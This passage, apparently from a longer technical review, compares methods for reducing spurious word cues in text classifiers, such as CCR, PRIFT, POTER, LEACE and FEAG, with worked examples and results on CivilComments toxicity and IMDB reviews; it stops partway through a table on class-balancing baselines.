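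On CivilComments, random selection did at least as well as selecting by disagreement, so finding informative comments gave no gain over a small random sample with balanced labels. Selecting by disagreement did better on the other three datasets, for example by 5.7 points on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, although the results varied considerably between runs.

### Weighting features by their effect

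*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) introduces the causally calibrated robust classifier (CCR), which combines error-based weights with feature selection. CCR starts with standard training of BERT, with an added layer of 128 features and a penalty on correlations between them. The penalty is meant to keep evidence from a cue and genuine evidence in separate features. CCR then retrains only the last layer.

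During retraining, CCR removes one feature at a time and checks how the prediction changes. The aim is to favour features with a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that the classifier gives the correct label with the feature and a different one without it. This probability is hard to compute directly, but causal theory gives a lower bound for feature $j$:

$$\text{PNS}_j \geq \max\bigl(0,\; P(\hat{y} = y \text{ with } j) - P(\hat{y} = y \text{ without } j)\bigr).$$

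If the correct label has a probability of 90% with the feature and 60% without it, the bound is 0.3. Zhou and Zhu print the second term as the probability of a wrong label, apparently by mistake, since that would favour features the classifier doesn't need. The training loss rewards a high average bound across the features.

The weights come from inverse propensity weighting, a statistical technique for data that under-represents some kinds of example. If a kind of example makes up a share $\hat{p}$ of the data, each such example gets the weight $1/\hat{p}$. CCR has no group labels, so Zhou and Zhu treat the correctly classified examples in each class as a majority group and the misclassified ones as a minority group.

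Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the first-stage model misses 400 of them and flags 200 harmless comments. The missed toxic comments are 4% of the data and get a weight of 25. The false alarms are 2% and get a weight of 50. The 8,800 correctly classified harmless comments get a weight of 1.1, so each false alarm counts about 44 times as much as one of them. This scheme therefore emphasises false alarms, unlike JTT's error set on CivilComments. It also gives toxic and harmless comments the same total weight.

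The feature test alone does not separate spurious cues from genuine ones. If the classifier relies heavily on identity mentions, removing the feature that encodes them will change many predictions, so the feature will seem necessary. CCR therefore depends on the weights to remove the correlation between cue and label, and Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that poor estimates of $\hat{p}$ leave the loss biased.

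CCR reached an average accuracy of 90.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.7% on CivilComments, using toxicity labels but no group labels for the training data. Zhou and Zhu cite 92.6% and 57.4% for standard training, 88.9% and 69.9% for group DRO, and 87.2% and 70.1% for DFR. The figures for standard training and group DRO match the 16-group results of Liu and colleagues, but Zhou and Zhu's description of the dataset lists only the four coarse groups. If they scored CCR on those four, the figures are not directly comparable, because scores on the four groups tend to be higher. Even if the groups match, CCR's 0.6-point lead over DFR in worst-group accuracy comes from a single run, which is far too little to show that CCR is better.

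Zhou and Zhu tested the parts of CCR separately on only one dataset, a set of Yelp reviews that imitate Hemingway's style when the rating is low and Shakespeare's when it is high. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with standard training, 85.8% with feature selection alone, 85.7% with the weights alone, 86.6% with only the penalty that separates the features, and 88.7% with the full method. Replacing CCR's weights with those of AFR, which depend on each example's loss, gave 89.2%, so the exact formula for the weights seems to matter little.

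### Correcting a classifier after deployment

All of these methods need training data, which a website's operators may not have if they bought or downloaded the classifier. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Shortcut Guardrail, a method that works on a classifier already in use. It needs neither the original training data nor a list of suspected cues.

It first looks for suspicious words by gradient attribution. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient shows how the classifier's output would change if that vector changed slightly. In a common version of the technique, the contribution of token $i$, with vector $e_i$, to the output score $s$ is

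$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}.$$

A prediction depends heavily on any token with a large contribution, so attribution can find a word like "performances" in the text a classifier is processing, even if nobody suspected that word beforehand.

Shortcut Guardrail then adds a small correcting module based on LoRA, a technique that keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, as in BERT, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. Li and colleagues train the module by masked contrastive learning so that the representation of a text stays much the same whichever single token is hidden, and a prediction should then no longer depend on one word.

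Li and colleagues report improvements in sentiment classification, toxicity detection and judging how two sentences relate, each on data where the cues no longer match the labels as they did in training. The approach suits film reviews, which usually express an opinion in several places. It is riskier for toxicity, because a single insult can make a comment toxic and its large attribution is then justified. A module that makes predictions less dependent on every individual word could therefore reduce false alarms but also miss more abuse.

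### Describing the cue in words

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between labelling every comment and naming no cue. Developers using its method, PRIFT, describe a cue in a natural-language prompt, and a language model turns the prompt into a vector that represents the cue. PRIFT then removes the part of each text's representation that lies along that vector.

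A basic projection of this kind, for a text with representation $h$, an average representation $m$ and a cue direction $u$ of length 1, is

$$h' = h - \bigl((h - m)\cdot u\bigr)\,u.$$

If a comment differs from the average by 3 units in the "mentions Muslims" direction and by 4 units in an unrelated direction, the projection removes the 3 and keeps the 4. Every comment then has the average value in the "mentions Muslims" direction. Because $m$ is subtracted first, the projection removes only each comment's deviation from the average and keeps what all comments have in common.

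Projecting out the cue direction works best when it is close to perpendicular to the toxicity direction. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the projection leaves 87% of the length of the toxicity direction, but at 26 degrees it leaves only 44%. A prompt about a group that is often the target of abuse might well produce a cue direction that partly encodes abuse.

Gao and colleagues report that PRIFT improves worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by "over 20%" compared with standard training. If this means percentage points, a baseline of 57.4% would rise above 77%, well above the results of JTT and group DRO on the 16 groups. If the improvement is relative, the baseline would rise to about 69%, similar to both methods.

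PRIFT can use true cue labels for each text, less information than that, or none at all, inferring the cue from the representations. Writing a prompt that describes the cue takes much less work than labelling 269,038 comments. But developers still have to know what to describe, so prompts alone do not help with a cue that nobody has thought of.

### When the errors are wrong labels

A comment can also count as an error because its label is wrong. If a crowd worker marked a harmless comment as toxic, a model that classifies it as harmless will be counted as wrong, and JTT will then repeat the mislabelled comment several times in the training data.

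Even with modest label noise, mislabelled comments can make up most of the error set. Suppose a classifier predicts the true label of 92.6% of comments, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. If its predictions stay the same, the error set will contain the comments it classified correctly but whose labels were flipped (9.3% of all comments) and the comments it misclassified whose labels are still correct (6.7%). About 58% of the error set would then be mislabelled. If 30% of the labels were flipped, the share would be 84%.

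Error-based selection can fail badly when labels are noisy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* cites earlier results in which JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% to 56.5% with 10% label noise and to 6.0% with 20%. In the paper's own test on Waterbirds, SELF scored 14.7% with 20% noise.

The study proposes POTER, which weights each training example without using a model's errors. It needs a reference set of validation examples, ideally from the groups in which the cue points to the wrong label. On CivilComments, these groups are harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. POTER represents all comments as vectors from a pretrained BERT that has not been trained on the toxicity task.

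Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of moving weight from a training comment to a reference comment is the squared distance between their vectors, and POTER allows movement only between comments with the same label. Solving the problem gives each training comment a number $f_i$, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that comment carried more weight. It is high for comments that are unlike the reference set or belong to a type that is already too common. The training weights are

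$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the differences sharper. With $\tau = 1$, a comment with $f_i = 1$ counts about 7.4 times as much as one with $f_i = 3$. POTER then rescales the weights so that both labels have the same total, caps the largest ones and trains a single model. On CivilComments, solving the transport problem takes about four seconds.

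A harmless comment mislabeled "toxic" is compared only with toxic reference comments. Its vector will probably be far from theirs, so it should get a low weight, whereas JTT would give it a high one.

With the original labels, POTER had an average accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on the 16 groups, compared with 92.1% and 58.6% for standard training and 89.9% and 69.0% for group DRO. LEIA had the study's highest worst-group accuracy, 72.9%. It adjusts a classifier's output along the directions in which the classifier's errors are concentrated, and uses group labels only for validation. Errors can therefore still be a useful signal when the labels are reasonably clean.

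The study's tests with flipped training labels, in which group DRO lost so much accuracy, also covered POTER and KNN-RAD. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours and then retrains the last layer. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Flipped labels | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 68.4% |
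| 20% | 57.2% | 65.4% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 50.1% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

POTER is clearly ahead of AFR at 10% noise, but AFR does as well or slightly better at 20% and 30%. The gap is much larger on Waterbirds, where POTER scored 85.3% and AFR 52.9% with 30% noise.

AFR's good result on CivilComments is weaker support for learning from errors than it seems. According to the study, when labels are noisy, validation selects settings that weight all examples nearly equally, because emphasising high-loss examples would mean emphasising wrong labels. AFR then largely stops using the errors and mainly balances the two labels, which helps on CivilComments because toxic comments are scarce.

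POTER avoids the noise problem by giving up much of the original aim. Developers have to choose a cue before they can build the reference set, and they need group labels and reliable toxicity labels for its comments. On Waterbirds, POTER still reached 89.3% when the reference set was the whole validation set without its group labels, compared with 90.9% for the usual version. But the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each type of bird, while in the CivilComments validation set 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 37% of harmless ones.

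## Whether to remove a word's influence or set it to its real effect

Methods such as JTT and group DRO change how much each training example counts, but they don't specify how much influence a word should have on the finished classifier. Some researchers think a spurious cue should have none, so that swapping "Spielberg" for another director's name never changes a prediction. Others reply that many of these cues carry real information. If a review is ambiguous, a closing "8/10" shows that the writer liked the film, and a classifier that ignores it will make avoidable mistakes.

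### Predictions that stay the same when the cue changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the demand for zero influence into a definition. Let $X(z)$ be a text as it would read if the cue had the value $z$ and everything else stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

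A sentiment classifier should, for example, give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so developers cannot check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a weaker, checkable condition, which depends on whether the label came before the text. Film reviewers form an opinion and then write, so the label comes first, and an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of the cue among reviews with the same label. When readers vote product reviews helpful or unhelpful, the text comes first. If the cue and the votes are linked only through a common cause, the scores must be independent of the cue across all reviews.

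The toxicity labels in CivilComments also come from readers. Independence across all comments would require scores to have the same distribution with and without an identity mention, although 16.4% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. That requirement is too strict, because comments that mention an identity may also contain more abuse in their other words. The derivation by Veitch and colleagues assumes that the rest of the text is statistically independent of the cue, and they warn that their method discards more information than necessary where this assumption fails.

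The method adds a penalty to the training loss for any distance between the scores of texts with and without the cue. One version of the penalty compares only texts with the same label, and the other compares all texts. Veitch and colleagues marked the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that the marks correlated with the rating, then switched the marks and measured how often BERT's predictions changed. The same-label penalty, which suits reviews, reduced the rate to 1.4%, while the all-texts penalty got it no lower than 2.8%. On the MNLI sentence pairs, the same-label penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and slightly lowered average accuracy. The all-texts penalty gave no improvement.

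Invariance helps when the link between cue and label changes. In data where positive reviews tended to be unhelpful, a standard classifier learned this link, and its accuracy fell below chance once the link was strongly reversed. The penalised classifiers lost less accuracy, though they did slightly worse on data like the training set. But Veitch and colleagues also prove that an invariant classifier ignores every part of the text that the cue influences, even parts that would help in any setting. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, but a classifier that is invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail.

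### Deleting the word or erasing its direction

The simplest way to remove a word's influence is to delete the word from every text before training and testing. The classifier then can't respond to the word itself, but it can still respond to anything that tends to appear with it, such as the phrase "same-sex marriage" when the deleted word is "gay".

Erasure methods change the vectors that represent texts inside the model. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from a text's vector, then projects the direction that classifier uses out of every vector, much as PRIFT does with a direction taken from a prompt. Other directions usually still contain traces of the cue, so INLP trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear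 classifier does better than guessing. To debias a finished text classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze its encoder, apply the projections to the encoder's output and refit the last layer.

On word vectors, a linear classifier initially distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A linear last layer can't use the gender information that remains, but a developer who adds more layers loses that protection. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) still describes nonlinear erasure as an open problem and notes that existing methods often lose much of the useful information.

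LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a cue exactly when texts with and without it have the same average vector. Making the averages equal is therefore enough. For a text's vector $x$, the edit that does so with the smallest average change is

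$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the direction that separates the two averages, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

Equal averages are a problem when the cue and the label are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure must then either destroy the linear evidence for the label or leave the cue detectable among examples with the same label. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a linear score averages $m_1$ on toxic comments and $m_0$ on harmless ones, regardless of identity mentions. If a share $\pi_1$ of comments with a mention is toxic, and a share $\pi_0$ of those without, the average scores of the two kinds of comment differ by

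$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

In CivilComments, $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is 0.085. A score that averages 1 on toxic comments and 0 on harmless ones is therefore 0.085 higher on average for comments with an identity mention than for those without, and LEACE has to close this gap. If it does so by the same amount for toxic and harmless comments, those with an identity mention will score 0.085 lower than comments with the same label and no mention. The classifier would then be a little more likely to miss abuse of the groups it was meant to protect.

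He and colleagues tested this on images rather than text. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models, the attribute that LEACE was supposed to erase could still be detected among examples with the same label. Their own variant makes the averages equal separately for each label. Ravfogel and colleagues had made a similar adjustment to INLP by training each round's classifier on examples with a single label.

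Erasure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, which erases a cue as LEACE does but keeps the covariance between the vectors and the label unchanged. They tested it on biographies, with gender as the cue for whether someone is a professor, and on toxic texts in three languages, with language as the cue. As the correlation between cue and label grew, SPLICE outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy. This advantage depends on how developers refit the last layer. Holsteg and colleagues prove that without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), both methods lead to identical predictions because they remove the same direction.

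### Averaging over edited versions

Developers can also leave the model alone and edit the text. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to write one version of a text for each value of the cue, then average the classifier's predictions. With $\tau(x,s)$ as the version of text $x$ that has cue value $s$, and $M$ as the classifier's predicted probability, the new prediction is

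$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s)).$$

If the editor changes only the cue, every version of a text leads to the same set of edits. The average therefore doesn't depend on the cue, as long as the weights $w_s$ don't either.

The best weight for each cue value is its probability in the training data given the rest of the text. A language model's own probability for each edited version can approximate this, but equal weights already rank the texts in the best possible order. Matton and colleagues show why with a model in which the cue and the other content are independent once the label is known. Each cue value then shifts the log-odds of the label by a constant:

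$$\lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}.$$

In CivilComments, identity mentions occur in 58.3% of toxic training comments and 37.9% of harmless ones. If the rest of a comment leaves the chance of toxicity at 50%, this model predicts 61% with a mention and 40% without, and the equally weighted average of the two is about 50%. Averaging distorts the probabilities more when the cue is strong, though it still ranks the texts correctly. If a cue value occurs in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, a text that should get 90% gets an average of 66%.

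Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on data with a cue of this strength and reversed the link at test time. In one task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue. The edits raised the AUC from 0.271 to 0.930, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. In the other task, the models judged solutions to maths problems, with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", as the cue. The edits raised the AUC from 0.062 to 0.725.

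The study didn't include toxicity or film reviews. Actors' names should be easy to swap, but an identity mention can be impossible to change without also changing how toxic the comment is, as with a slur, which names a group and insults it in one word.

### Words that a label depends on

The case against full removal begins with a distinction between two kinds of "spurious" word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares "Spielberg" in a film review with "not" in a sentence pair. A reader can judge the review's sentiment without the director's name, but has to know whether a sentence says "will grow" or "will not grow" to tell whether it contradicts another one.

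They express the difference with two probabilities. For a word $x_i$ in a text with label $y$, the *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label $y$. Writing $Y(\cdot)$ for the label after such a change, and leaving out the rest of the text, which stays fixed,

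$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\bigr),$$

$$\text{PS} = P\bigl(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\bigr).$$

"Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with other words.

Joshi and colleagues tested how debiasing affects each kind of cue, using sentence pairs from MNLI. The irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to some pairs so that it usually went with one label. The necessary cue was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. They then used INLP to erase each cue from a RoBERTa model's representations. Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly lowered accuracy on the minority group, apparently because it also removed combinations of features that the model needed.

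Balancing the data did not stop word overlap from affecting the model either. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels did badly on low-overlap pairs. The same experiment with "!!" as the cue produced no large difference. Overlap was also as easy to detect in the model's representations after balancing as before. Detecting a cue after debiasing therefore does not by itself show that the debiasing failed.

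The main results of Veitch and colleagues assume correlations with irrelevant features. Joshi and colleagues, who direct part of their argument at this work, think necessary features are more common in language tasks. The disagreement is partly about what "spurious" means. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, contrasts invariance with a stricter standard under which no single word should predict the label, so that even "boring" is spurious in a film review.

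A rating such as "8/10" fits neither category well. It is redundant in a review full of praise, but it may be the best evidence available in an ambiguous one. A classifier therefore has to learn how much such a cue matters.

### Estimating a word's effect

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimate how much a word changes the label and then train the classifier to give it that much influence. They call the method Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG). Let $T$ be 1 if a text contains the word and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the rest of the text. The average treatment effect is the average change in the label from adding the word and keeping the rest:

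$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[Y \mid X, \text{do}(T=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_X\bigl[Y \mid X, \text{do}(T=0)\bigr].$$

The term "do" means that someone sets $T$ by editing the text, as opposed to finding texts that already have that value.

The direct estimate uses an ordinary classifier $g$. It compares the classifier's predictions with and without the word and averages the difference over $n$ texts:

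$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(X_i, 1) - g(X_i, 0)\bigr).$$

The effect that a classifier learns for "kill" tends to be too high because comments with the word often contain other violent language. The classifier may attribute the toxicity of that language to "kill".

FEAG therefore adds a correction based on the classifier's errors:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\bigl(Y_i - g(X_i, T_i)\bigr).$$

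The weight $\alpha_i$ is positive for texts with the word and negative for texts without it, and it is largest in magnitude when the word's presence or absence is unlikely given the rest of the text. If a share $p$ of texts with similar content contain the word, the ideal weight is $1/p$ for a text with the word and $-1/(1-p)$ for a text without it.

In this invented example, "kill" adds 10 percentage points to the chance of toxicity in both violent and calm comments. The classifier ignores the context and predicts a 52% chance of toxicity when "kill" appears and 18% otherwise.

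| Context | Contains "kill" | Comments | Actually toxic | Predicted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | Yes | 40 | 60% | 52% | 1.25 |
| Violent | No | 10 | 50% | 18% | −5 |
| Calm | Yes | 10 | 20% | 52% | 5 |
| Calm | No | 40 | 10% | 18% | −1.25 |

The direct estimate is 52 − 18 = 34 points. The weighted errors add up to 4 − 16 − 16 + 4 = −24 comments. Dividing by the total of 100 comments gives a correction of −24 points, which leaves the true effect of 10 points. Nearly all of the correction comes from the 20 comments in which "kill" is unexpectedly present or absent.

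Estimators of this kind are called doubly robust, because errors in the classifier and errors in the weights can make up for each other. The usual way to get the weights is to estimate $p$ and divide by it, which is unstable for text. If "kill" appears in 1% of comments about happy events, the weight is 100, and an estimate of 0.5% would double it. FEAG instead trains a network to output the weights directly by minimising

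$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha(X,T)^2 - 2\bigl(\alpha(X,1) - \alpha(X,0)\bigr)\bigr].$$

For texts with the same content, this expression is $p\,\alpha_1^2 + (1-p)\,\alpha_0^2 - 2(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)$. Its minimum is at the same ideal weights, $\alpha_1 = 1/p$ and $\alpha_0 = -1/(1-p)$, and finding it doesn't require dividing by an uncertain estimate. The method is called the Riesz estimator, after the theorem that guarantees that such weights exist.

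Bansal and Sharma tested the estimators on CivilComments texts with an artificial marker whose effect they had set. When the effect was 50 points and the marker contradicted the expected label in 5% of comments, the direct estimate from BERT was off by 17 points, the version that estimates $p$ by 31, and the Riesz version by 1.5. With DistilBERT and only 1% of such comments, the Riesz error rose to about 16 points. The correction fails without enough examples that go against the pattern.

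### Training towards the estimate

To give the classifier the estimated effect $\tau$, FEAG makes a second copy of each training text with the word added or removed. It then has to choose a label for the copy. For a positive effect, the rules are:

1. If the edit adds the word, positive labels stay. Each negative label becomes positive with probability $\tau / P(Y=0 \mid T=0)$.
2. If the edit removes the word, negative labels stay. Each positive label becomes negative with probability $\tau / P(Y=1 \mid T=1)$.

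The share of positive labels then changes by exactly $\tau$ in each case. (Bansal and Sharma print the first denominator in both rules, apparently by mistake.) They estimated an effect of 15.8 points for "kill", compared with 18.5 from the direct method. With the 15.8-point estimate, if 51% of comments without the word are harmless, 31% of those are relabeled toxic in the copies that add "kill". The copies count a tenth as much as the originals in training. Developers who want the word to have no effect can set $\tau$ to zero, so that every copy keeps its label.

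FEAG chooses which labels to change at random, which fits poorly with the argument for the method. "8/10" matters because it settles ambiguous reviews, but FEAG is as likely to change the label of a scathing review as that of an ambiguous one. The classifier therefore learns how much the rating matters on average, but doesn't directly learn in which reviews it matters.

### What happened with "kill" and with numeric ratings

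For the main CivilComments test, Bansal and Sharma balanced the labels and strengthened the link between "kill" and toxicity. They trained a rough toxicity classifier, then discarded 95% of the comments containing "kill" that it classified as non-toxic. The four groups are toxic and non-toxic comments, each with and without "kill". The published accuracies fit a test set of 844 comments, in which 203 of the 249 comments with "kill" are toxic. The other 46, which are non-toxic, are the worst group for every method below. Accuracies are averages over three runs of BERT, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group averages.

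| Method, "kill" | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.4% | 5.8% | 65.2% |
| Deleting the word | 78.4% | 15.2% | 66.0% |
| INLP | 78.6% | 6.5% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | 77.3% | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO | 73.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% |
| FEAG, zero effect | 78.9% | 11.6% | 65.9% |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 79.7% | 10.1% | 66.3% |

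FEAG with the estimated effect has the highest average accuracy, but by only 0.3 points over standard training, and its worst-group accuracy is far below group DRO's. The most surprising result is in the second row, where the classifier never saw "kill" but still misjudged 85% of the harmless comments that had contained it. The sampling probably explains this, since it removed most of the comments with "kill" that looked harmless and kept those that looked toxic for other reasons. Changing how the classifier treats the word could not have helped much with those comments.

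The IMDB test suits the argument about useful cues better. Bansal and Sharma selected reviews that contain a high rating (7, 8 or 9) or a low one (2, 3 or 4). They replaced the high ratings with the word "Treated" and deleted the low ones, so the classifier had to learn what the marker meant from 1,354 training reviews. The marker agrees with the sentiment about 90% of the time. The minority groups are negative reviews with a high rating and positive reviews with a low one, and the published scores are consistent with group sizes of 63 and 77 test reviews, respectively.

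| Method, ratings | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 5.8% | 56.3% |
| Deleting the marker | 78.7% | 69.3% | 76.8% |
| INLP | 58.8% | 49.8% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | 77.5% | 65.1% | 74.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.3% | 55.6% | 73.4% |
| FEAG, zero effect | 89.3% | 33.3% | 68.0% |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% | 63.4% |

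The best method depends on the measure. FEAG with the estimated effect ranks first on average accuracy but second to last on worst-group accuracy. Deleting the marker gives the highest worst-group and average group accuracy, but lowers average accuracy by ten points. INLP ranks fourth of seven on worst-group accuracy and barely beats standard training on average group accuracy, because it loses almost as much on the two majority groups as it gains on the two minority groups. In the published table, deleting the marker, subsampling and group DRO all have higher average group accuracy than FEAG, although the caption lists FEAG as the highest.

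FEAG's lead in average accuracy is poor evidence that its estimate of the marker's effect helped. FEAG scored 1.4 points above the 88.0% that a program looking only at the marker would get, judging by the group sizes that fit the scores. Setting the effect to zero instead of the estimated 52.5 points gave almost the same average accuracy and more than double the worst-group accuracy. But the zero setting did not remove the marker's influence. It got 33.3% of the negative reviews with a high rating right, compared with 79.4% when the marker was deleted, probably because the original reviews, in which the marker still predicts the label, count ten times as much as the edited copies.

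The groups are also small enough for chance to matter. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the ratings was 70.4% when Bansal and Sharma used DistilBERT, about 15 points higher than with BERT. They also caution that their causal assumptions may not hold on IMDB. FEAG relies on the assumption that someone reads a text and then labels it. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, so editing "8/10" out of a review would not have changed its label.

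The experiment with the artificial marker shows that when a cue has a real effect, a classifier that uses it correctly can still have very low worst-group accuracy. Bansal and Sharma flipped a coin to decide whether to relabel each harmless comment containing the marker as toxic. Only chance separates the comments that kept their harmless label from those that were relabeled, so no classifier can tell them apart. FEAG with the estimated effect reached 87.6% average accuracy and 4.1% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 66.0% and 43.2%.

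The right score to use depends on whether the link between cue and label will last. "8/10" is likely to mean praise on any review site. The share of comments about Muslims that are toxic varies with the website and the news, and a classifier that relies on that share may fail when it changes.

### Why identity words may need an effect of zero

Bansal and Sharma also estimated the effect of single words on the toxicity labels in CivilComments:

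| Word | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|
| gay | 22.3 |
| racist | 14.6 |
| black | 12.9 |
| white | 9.9 |
| hate | 5.8 |
| guys | 0.1 |

This estimate gives "gay" a larger effect on toxicity than "racist" or "hate". If developers trained a classifier to match it, the word "gay" would raise the toxicity score of "I am a gay man" by about 22 points. Bansal and Sharma suspect that annotators' biases inflate the figures for "gay" and "black". Training a classifier to match effects estimated from biased labels would teach it the bias and make that bias appear statistically supported.

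Fairness can require setting a word's effect to zero even if the estimate of its real effect is correct. A website that hides a harmless comment because other people's comments with the same word were abusive penalises the commenter for what others wrote. Veitch and colleagues point out that invariance to a protected attribute such as race or sex is the same as counterfactual fairness, an established standard that a decision must not change if only the attribute changes. Bansal and Sharma also recommend a zero effect where fairness demands it.

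Debiasing a classifier by making it invariant requires care in choosing what it should ignore. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because an attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs. This is often the case in toxicity detection. A classifier that is invariant to whether a comment mentions a group has to score "I hate Muslims" like "I hate Mondays", and so misses the hatred. Invariance only to which group is mentioned is much easier to defend, since it requires the same score for "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Christians".

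FEAG with a zero effect adds or deletes a word, so it targets the first kind of invariance. Deleting "gay" from a comment that uses it as an insult may leave a harmless sentence with a toxic label. Swapping one identity for another often avoids this, but not when the word is an insult only because of the group it names.

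## How much of the gain comes from class balance and model selection

When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose by 13 points. Adding identity labels raised it by less than one point more. Sceptics conclude that debiasing on this dataset has little to do with word cues. The strongest version of their claim is that developers can get most of the gain from any published method by balancing the two labels and choosing the right checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), without knowing which identity groups each training comment mentions. Idrissi and colleagues end their study by asking whether benchmarks like this one reflect a real problem, and whether they leave room to improve on simple balancing.

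### Why toxic comments suffer whatever the cue

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split a classifier's prediction into three factors. If $x_{\text{core}}$ is the content that determines the label and $a$ is an attribute such as an identity mention, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \times P(y).$$

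The first factor is the genuine evidence, the second is what the cue adds, and the third is how common the label is. In the WILDS training set, 11.3% of comments are toxic, so the third factor alone gives odds of 7.8 to 1 against "toxic". Suppose a comment's wording is five times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and the cue adds nothing. The chance of toxicity is then 39%, and the classifier predicts "non-toxic". If both labels were equally common, the chance would be 83%.

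A classifier with standard training therefore misses toxic comments about every identity, as well as those that mention none. Class balancing changes only the third factor, but this raises accuracy on all eight toxic groups. Worst-group accuracy rises too, because the group with the lowest accuracy under standard training is usually a toxic one.

By the same arithmetic, a score of 50% under balanced labels corresponds to 11.3% under the original ones. If a classifier's scores are well calibrated, lowering its threshold from 50% to 11.3% should flag roughly the same comments as retraining with balanced classes, with less computation. Neither Idrissi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues include this baseline.

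### Plain balancing beside group DRO and JTT

Idrissi and colleagues tested four simple baselines. They balanced either the classes or the groups in the data, either by subsampling or by drawing training examples in equal proportions.

They gave every method the same tuning budget of 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and ran each combination five times. They then kept the combination and the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the results for BERT on CivilComments, with standard deviations over the five runs:

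| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 61.3% ± 2.0 |
| Class subsampling | No | 51.2% ± 3.0 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 67.5% ± 0.6 |
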